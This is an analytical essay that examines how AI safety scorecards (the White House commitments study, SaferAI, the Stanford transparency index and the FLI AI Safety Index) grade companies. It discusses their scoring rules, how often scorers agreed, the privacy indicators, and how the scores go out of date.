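Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting their model weights. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the company's safeguards. But the score covers what companies disclose about their security, so a zero doesn't necessarily mean that a company's defenses are weak, and companies have decent reasons not to describe their defenses in detail. Wang and colleagues accept this, but they point out that at least one company had met each of the three indicators, which suggests that the others could disclose more.

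The 17% average also depends on how the researchers treated Palantir, a data-analysis company. In their detailed table, they gave it all three points by default because, as far as they knew, it didn't develop frontier models. With those points, the average is 23%. The 17% figure gives Palantir no points. Leaving Palantir out gives 18%, which seems the fairest number and is close enough to 17% that the main finding still holds.

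The overall scores also differ between the paper's text and its table of individual scores. In the text, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI tie at 83%, but in the table Anthropic has 80% and Microsoft has 73%. The table is probably right, because only its scores produce the paper's average of 74.4% for the six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, the industry safety group.

#### Points for doing nothing, and half marks for keeping a promise

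The 92% score for marking AI-generated content is too generous because many of the companies' flagship models didn't produce audio or images, and the researchers automatically gave those companies all four points. Inflection, which makes the chatbot Pi, scored 37% overall with those points. If those four indicators were excluded, it would have met seven of the remaining 26, or 27%.

The score for encouraging outsiders to report flaws is too harsh. The White House text let companies either set up a new reward scheme or add their AI systems to an existing one. Wang and colleagues made each option a separate indicator, so Google, Meta, Amazon and Adobe, which had each extended an existing scheme, got half marks for doing what they had promised. So did Inflection, which had set up a new one. If either option had earned full marks, the average would have been 50% instead of 34%.

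The scoring method also explains part of the gap between Frontier Model Forum members, which averaged about 74%, and other companies, which averaged roughly 40%. Members received two of the 30 possible points for belonging to the forum, because the researchers treated membership as evidence of sharing information about risks. Those two points account for about seven percentage points of the gap. The rest probably reflects differences in what the companies had published.

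#### How often the scorers agreed

Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. All four then discussed the other 117 cases until they reached a decision. They call this level of agreement "substantial", but two people tossing coins would agree half the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. If each scorer said yes about 53% of the time, which was the final rate, luck alone would produce agreement of about 50%, so:

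κ = (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51

A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Statisticians usually call 0.51 moderate. That isn't bad for commitments this vague, but a difference of one or two points between companies, such as OpenAI's one-point lead over Anthropic, shouldn't carry much weight.

The researchers published a reason for every score, so companies and readers can challenge individual scores. They don't mention giving the companies a chance to correct the scores before publication.

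#### The one privacy indicator

Only one of the 30 indicators, "advancing privacy", concerns privacy. To pass it, a company had to show that it was trying to reduce privacy risks from model outputs or from storing user data. Google and Amazon had also tested their models for privacy failures, but none of the red-teaming indicators required this.

Ten companies passed: Amazon, Apple, Cohere, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir and Salesforce. Some had built something substantial, such as Apple's cloud system designed for private AI processing and Salesforce's tool that removes personal details from prompts. Others passed more easily. Meta got the point for publishing a privacy guide to generative AI and enlarging its privacy teams, and OpenAI got it for documenting how it tries to minimize personal information in training.

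Adobe, Anthropic, Inflection, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI failed. Anthropic's result is odd, because at the time it trained on users' chats only if they opted in, while OpenAI trained on them unless users opted out. Keeping chats out of training surely reduces the risk that a model will repeat them. The researchers wrote only that they had found no relevant evidence for Anthropic, so they most likely missed the policy or didn't think it counted.

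They also gave a company credit for helpful steps even when it acted contrary to them elsewhere, which was a reasonable way to handle such a vague promise.

### How to score silence

The evidence rule often affects a company's score more than anything the company did. Suppose Fernway, the invented chatbot company, makes the same commitments and publishes evidence that it meets 15 of the 30 indicators and fails five. It discloses nothing about the other ten.

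| Rule | Calculation | Fernway's score |
|---|---|---|
| Silence counts as failure | 15 / 30 | 50% |
| Silence is left out | 15 / 20 | 75% |

The argument for counting silence as failure is mostly about incentives. Fernway chose to make its promises in public and can raise its score at any time by publishing evidence. If scorers leave silence out, Fernway could also raise its score from 75% to 100% by deleting the pages that reveal its five failures. Under the stricter rule, deleting those pages would not change its score.

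The argument for leaving a company's silence out of its score is that the score should describe what the company did. Most readers will take 50% to mean that Fernway broke half its promises, when the evidence shows five failures in 30. Fernway may also never have promised to publish anything, since only one of the eight White House commitments, the one on public reporting, required it. A company may also keep quiet about its security to protect its users.

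Neither score shows how uncertain the result is. Fernway may have met all ten undisclosed indicators or none, so its true score is between 50% and 83%. The simplest solution is to publish three numbers, in this case 15 met, 5 failed and 10 undisclosed. If a scorecard has to give a single figure, counting undisclosed indicators as failures seems the better rule for public promises, as long as the scorers call the result a measure of demonstrated compliance.

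Wang and colleagues used the stricter rule, which lowered some companies' scores far more than others'. They found no relevant evidence for Apple on 14 of the 30 indicators. Leaving those indicators out would raise Apple's score from 13% to 25%. OpenAI's score would rise only from 83% to 86%, and Anthropic's from 80% to 86%.

### Grading the promises in safety frameworks

For their December 2025 comparison of safety frameworks, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded each of the twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. They graded what the companies had written, without checking whether the companies followed it. A company whose staff ignored an excellent framework could therefore score higher than a careful company that had written little down.

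Anthropic had the highest grade, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers accept that low grades may be natural in a young field, since they borrowed their standards from industries with decades of practice. So they also calculated the grade a company would get if it matched the best existing commitments on each criterion. That grade was 54%, three times the median.

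The gap was widest in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. A company that combined the best existing promises would score 75% there, while the median score was 20%. Seven of the twelve companies got nothing for internal audit, and only Anthropic described in any detail a role like an executive in charge of risk. The zeros for internal audit are hard to excuse, because setting up an audit team doesn't depend on unsolved science. Every company also scored less than 25% for defining acceptable risk, but that is easier to understand, because nobody has a good method yet for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe.

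A low grade here means a promise was missing or vague, so it isn't evidence that a company broke one. The grades also date from late 2025, before Anthropic and xAI replaced their frameworks.

SaferAI updated its ranking in July 2026. That month a separate panel of experts also graded safety frameworks for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The panel used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence but decided the grades itself, giving Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The B- is probably surprising next to SaferAI's 34%. Some of the frameworks had changed between the two assessments, but most of the difference probably comes from the scale. SaferAI's percentage measures the distance from an ideal, while reviewers giving letter grades have to decide for themselves how good a framework must be to earn a B-.

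### Scoring disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run from Stanford, scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build a model, what the model can do and how people use it. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in the newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14.

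The 2025 edition covers a different list of companies and has new indicators on how companies acquire data, what they disclose about usage data and how they monitor their models, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that the same companies became more secretive. Readers would need each company's results on the unchanged indicators to know how much of the fall came from companies disclosing less.

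Seven of the 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted reports on their own models, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*. The index team prepared the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. A company that prepares its own report is less likely to lose a point over a web page that somebody overlooked.

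Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* goes too far in describing xAI as sharing no information about its models' risks or what it does to reduce them. xAI had published safety test results for Grok 4 in August 2025, before this edition of the index came out. The description may be fair for Grok 3, the model the index scored.

Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were far more open. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that these four companies earned about five times as many points on average as the other nine on matters such as training data and computing power. Perhaps this is because corporate customers ask hard questions before signing a contract and most people with a free chatbot account don't. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum scored in the middle. The index team suspects that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly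 low rank but gain little from a very high one.

A high transparency score doesn't mean that a company protects its users' privacy. A company could earn points for disclosing that it trains on every chat, keeps them all forever and offers no opt-out, while a competitor that deleted every chat overnight without saying so could earn none. Disclosure is still worth scoring because outsiders can't check a company's other practices without it.

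### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index combines companies' promises, disclosures and conduct. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts reviewed nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas. The institute gathered public evidence up to June 3 and sent the companies a survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai answered. xAI did not respond, for the first time since the first edition.

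The experts gave each company a letter grade in each area they reviewed. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the results across the six areas. The table shows the overall results and the three areas that come closest to measuring promises, disclosure and conduct.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks (promises) | Information sharing (disclosure) | Current harms (conduct) |
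|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | B- | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | D | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | D | C- |
| xAI | D | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral | Not included | F | F | D- | F |

Meta scored higher on its promises than on its conduct, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which had not published safety frameworks, scored higher on conduct. This is a good reason not to use a safety framework as a guide to how a company behaves. The conduct grades are based on real incidents and on tests of how models respond to harmful requests. xAI received an F for conduct after reports that Grok had generated sexualized images of real people, including children.

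The area grades also need careful reading, because the experts could weight each indicator as they liked and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Readers can't tell whether seven experts agreed on a C or some gave a B and others a D. Since the December edition, the institute has added two indicators to the "current harms" area, one on major incidents and one on military use, so part of a company's change in grade there may come from the new indicators.

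Some indicators also have little to do with whether a company keeps its commitments. For example, companies can get credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely.

The institute presents the index partly as a check on commitments. Cumming (2025) announced the December edition under the headline *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. But the experts grade companies against a general standard of good practice rather than each company's own promises, so an F doesn't prove that a company broke any of them. The institute also says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true.

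Its strongest finding about commitments is in the text of the July report, where the experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) made this its main story. Most of these changes are revisions to commitments, so readers can confirm them by comparing the old and new frameworks without relying on the grades.

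#### The user-privacy indicator

User privacy is one of the nine indicators under "current harms", and the institute doesn't publish a separate grade for it. If an expert weighted all nine equally, privacy would make up one ninth of one sixth of the overall grade, or just under 2%, so handling chats badly would barely lower a company's grade. Anthropic has the highest overall grade and trains on personal chats by default.

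The institute defines the indicator as how well a company protects user data from "extraction, exposure, or inappropriate use by models". Its two parts in July 2025 were whether the company trained on users' inputs by default and whether people could download its best model and run it on their own machines, which would keep their conversations away from the company. The institute said people could do this with the best models from DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), but not with those from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI.

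A hospital can protect its data well by downloading a model and running it on its own servers, but that doesn't protect people who use DeepSeek's app. In 2025 researchers at Wiz, a security company, found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million records, including users' prompts in plain text. DeepSeek closed it within about half an hour of being told but never replied to the researchers. The institute lists this leak under major incidents in its 2026 index. The leak is better evidence about privacy than either part of the 2025 indicator, because it shows what happened to people's chats.

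#### Several scorecards, some of the same people

Agreement between scorecards is weaker evidence when they share sources. Anthropic came first in both SaferAI's grading and the AI Safety Index, but the panel behind the index used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for safety frameworks, so the two results aren't independent.

The Stanford studies also share authors. Kevin Klyman helped write the White House study, the comparison of six companies' privacy policies and the newest transparency index, and Rishi Bommasani worked on two of the three. Klyman joined Google in October 2025. The index team discloses this and says that it finished all the scores before he joined and that Bommasani reviewed his contributions. That is a sensible way to handle it, and there's no sign that the move affected any score. Still, if a shared author misreads a help page, the same mistake could appear in several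 studies and look like confirmation.

### How scores go out of date

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed whether seven companies train on user data by default, and Anthropic was the only "no." That was correct at the time, but within weeks Anthropic announced that it would start training on user data unless users opted out. Anyone who chose Claude that October because of the institute's entry would have been misled.

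The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) first listed the change in its December edition, as one of the areas where Anthropic had got worse. Anthropic still received the best score in every area.

The 2026 index has the same weakness, since its evidence stops on June 3, six days before Anthropic's 30-day storage rule for its most capable models took effect. The experts also couldn't have known about the Medicare breach in Australia that month. Because the index appears twice a year, it will always miss some events like these.

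Scorers could date every answer and link to a saved copy of the page it was based on. They should also keep old answers when they add new ones, because overwriting Anthropic's "no" with a "yes" would hide that its policy had changed. Readers can check an entry about whether a company trains on user data by default against the company's current settings page in a minute, and it's worth doing before quoting the entry or choosing a chatbot because of it.
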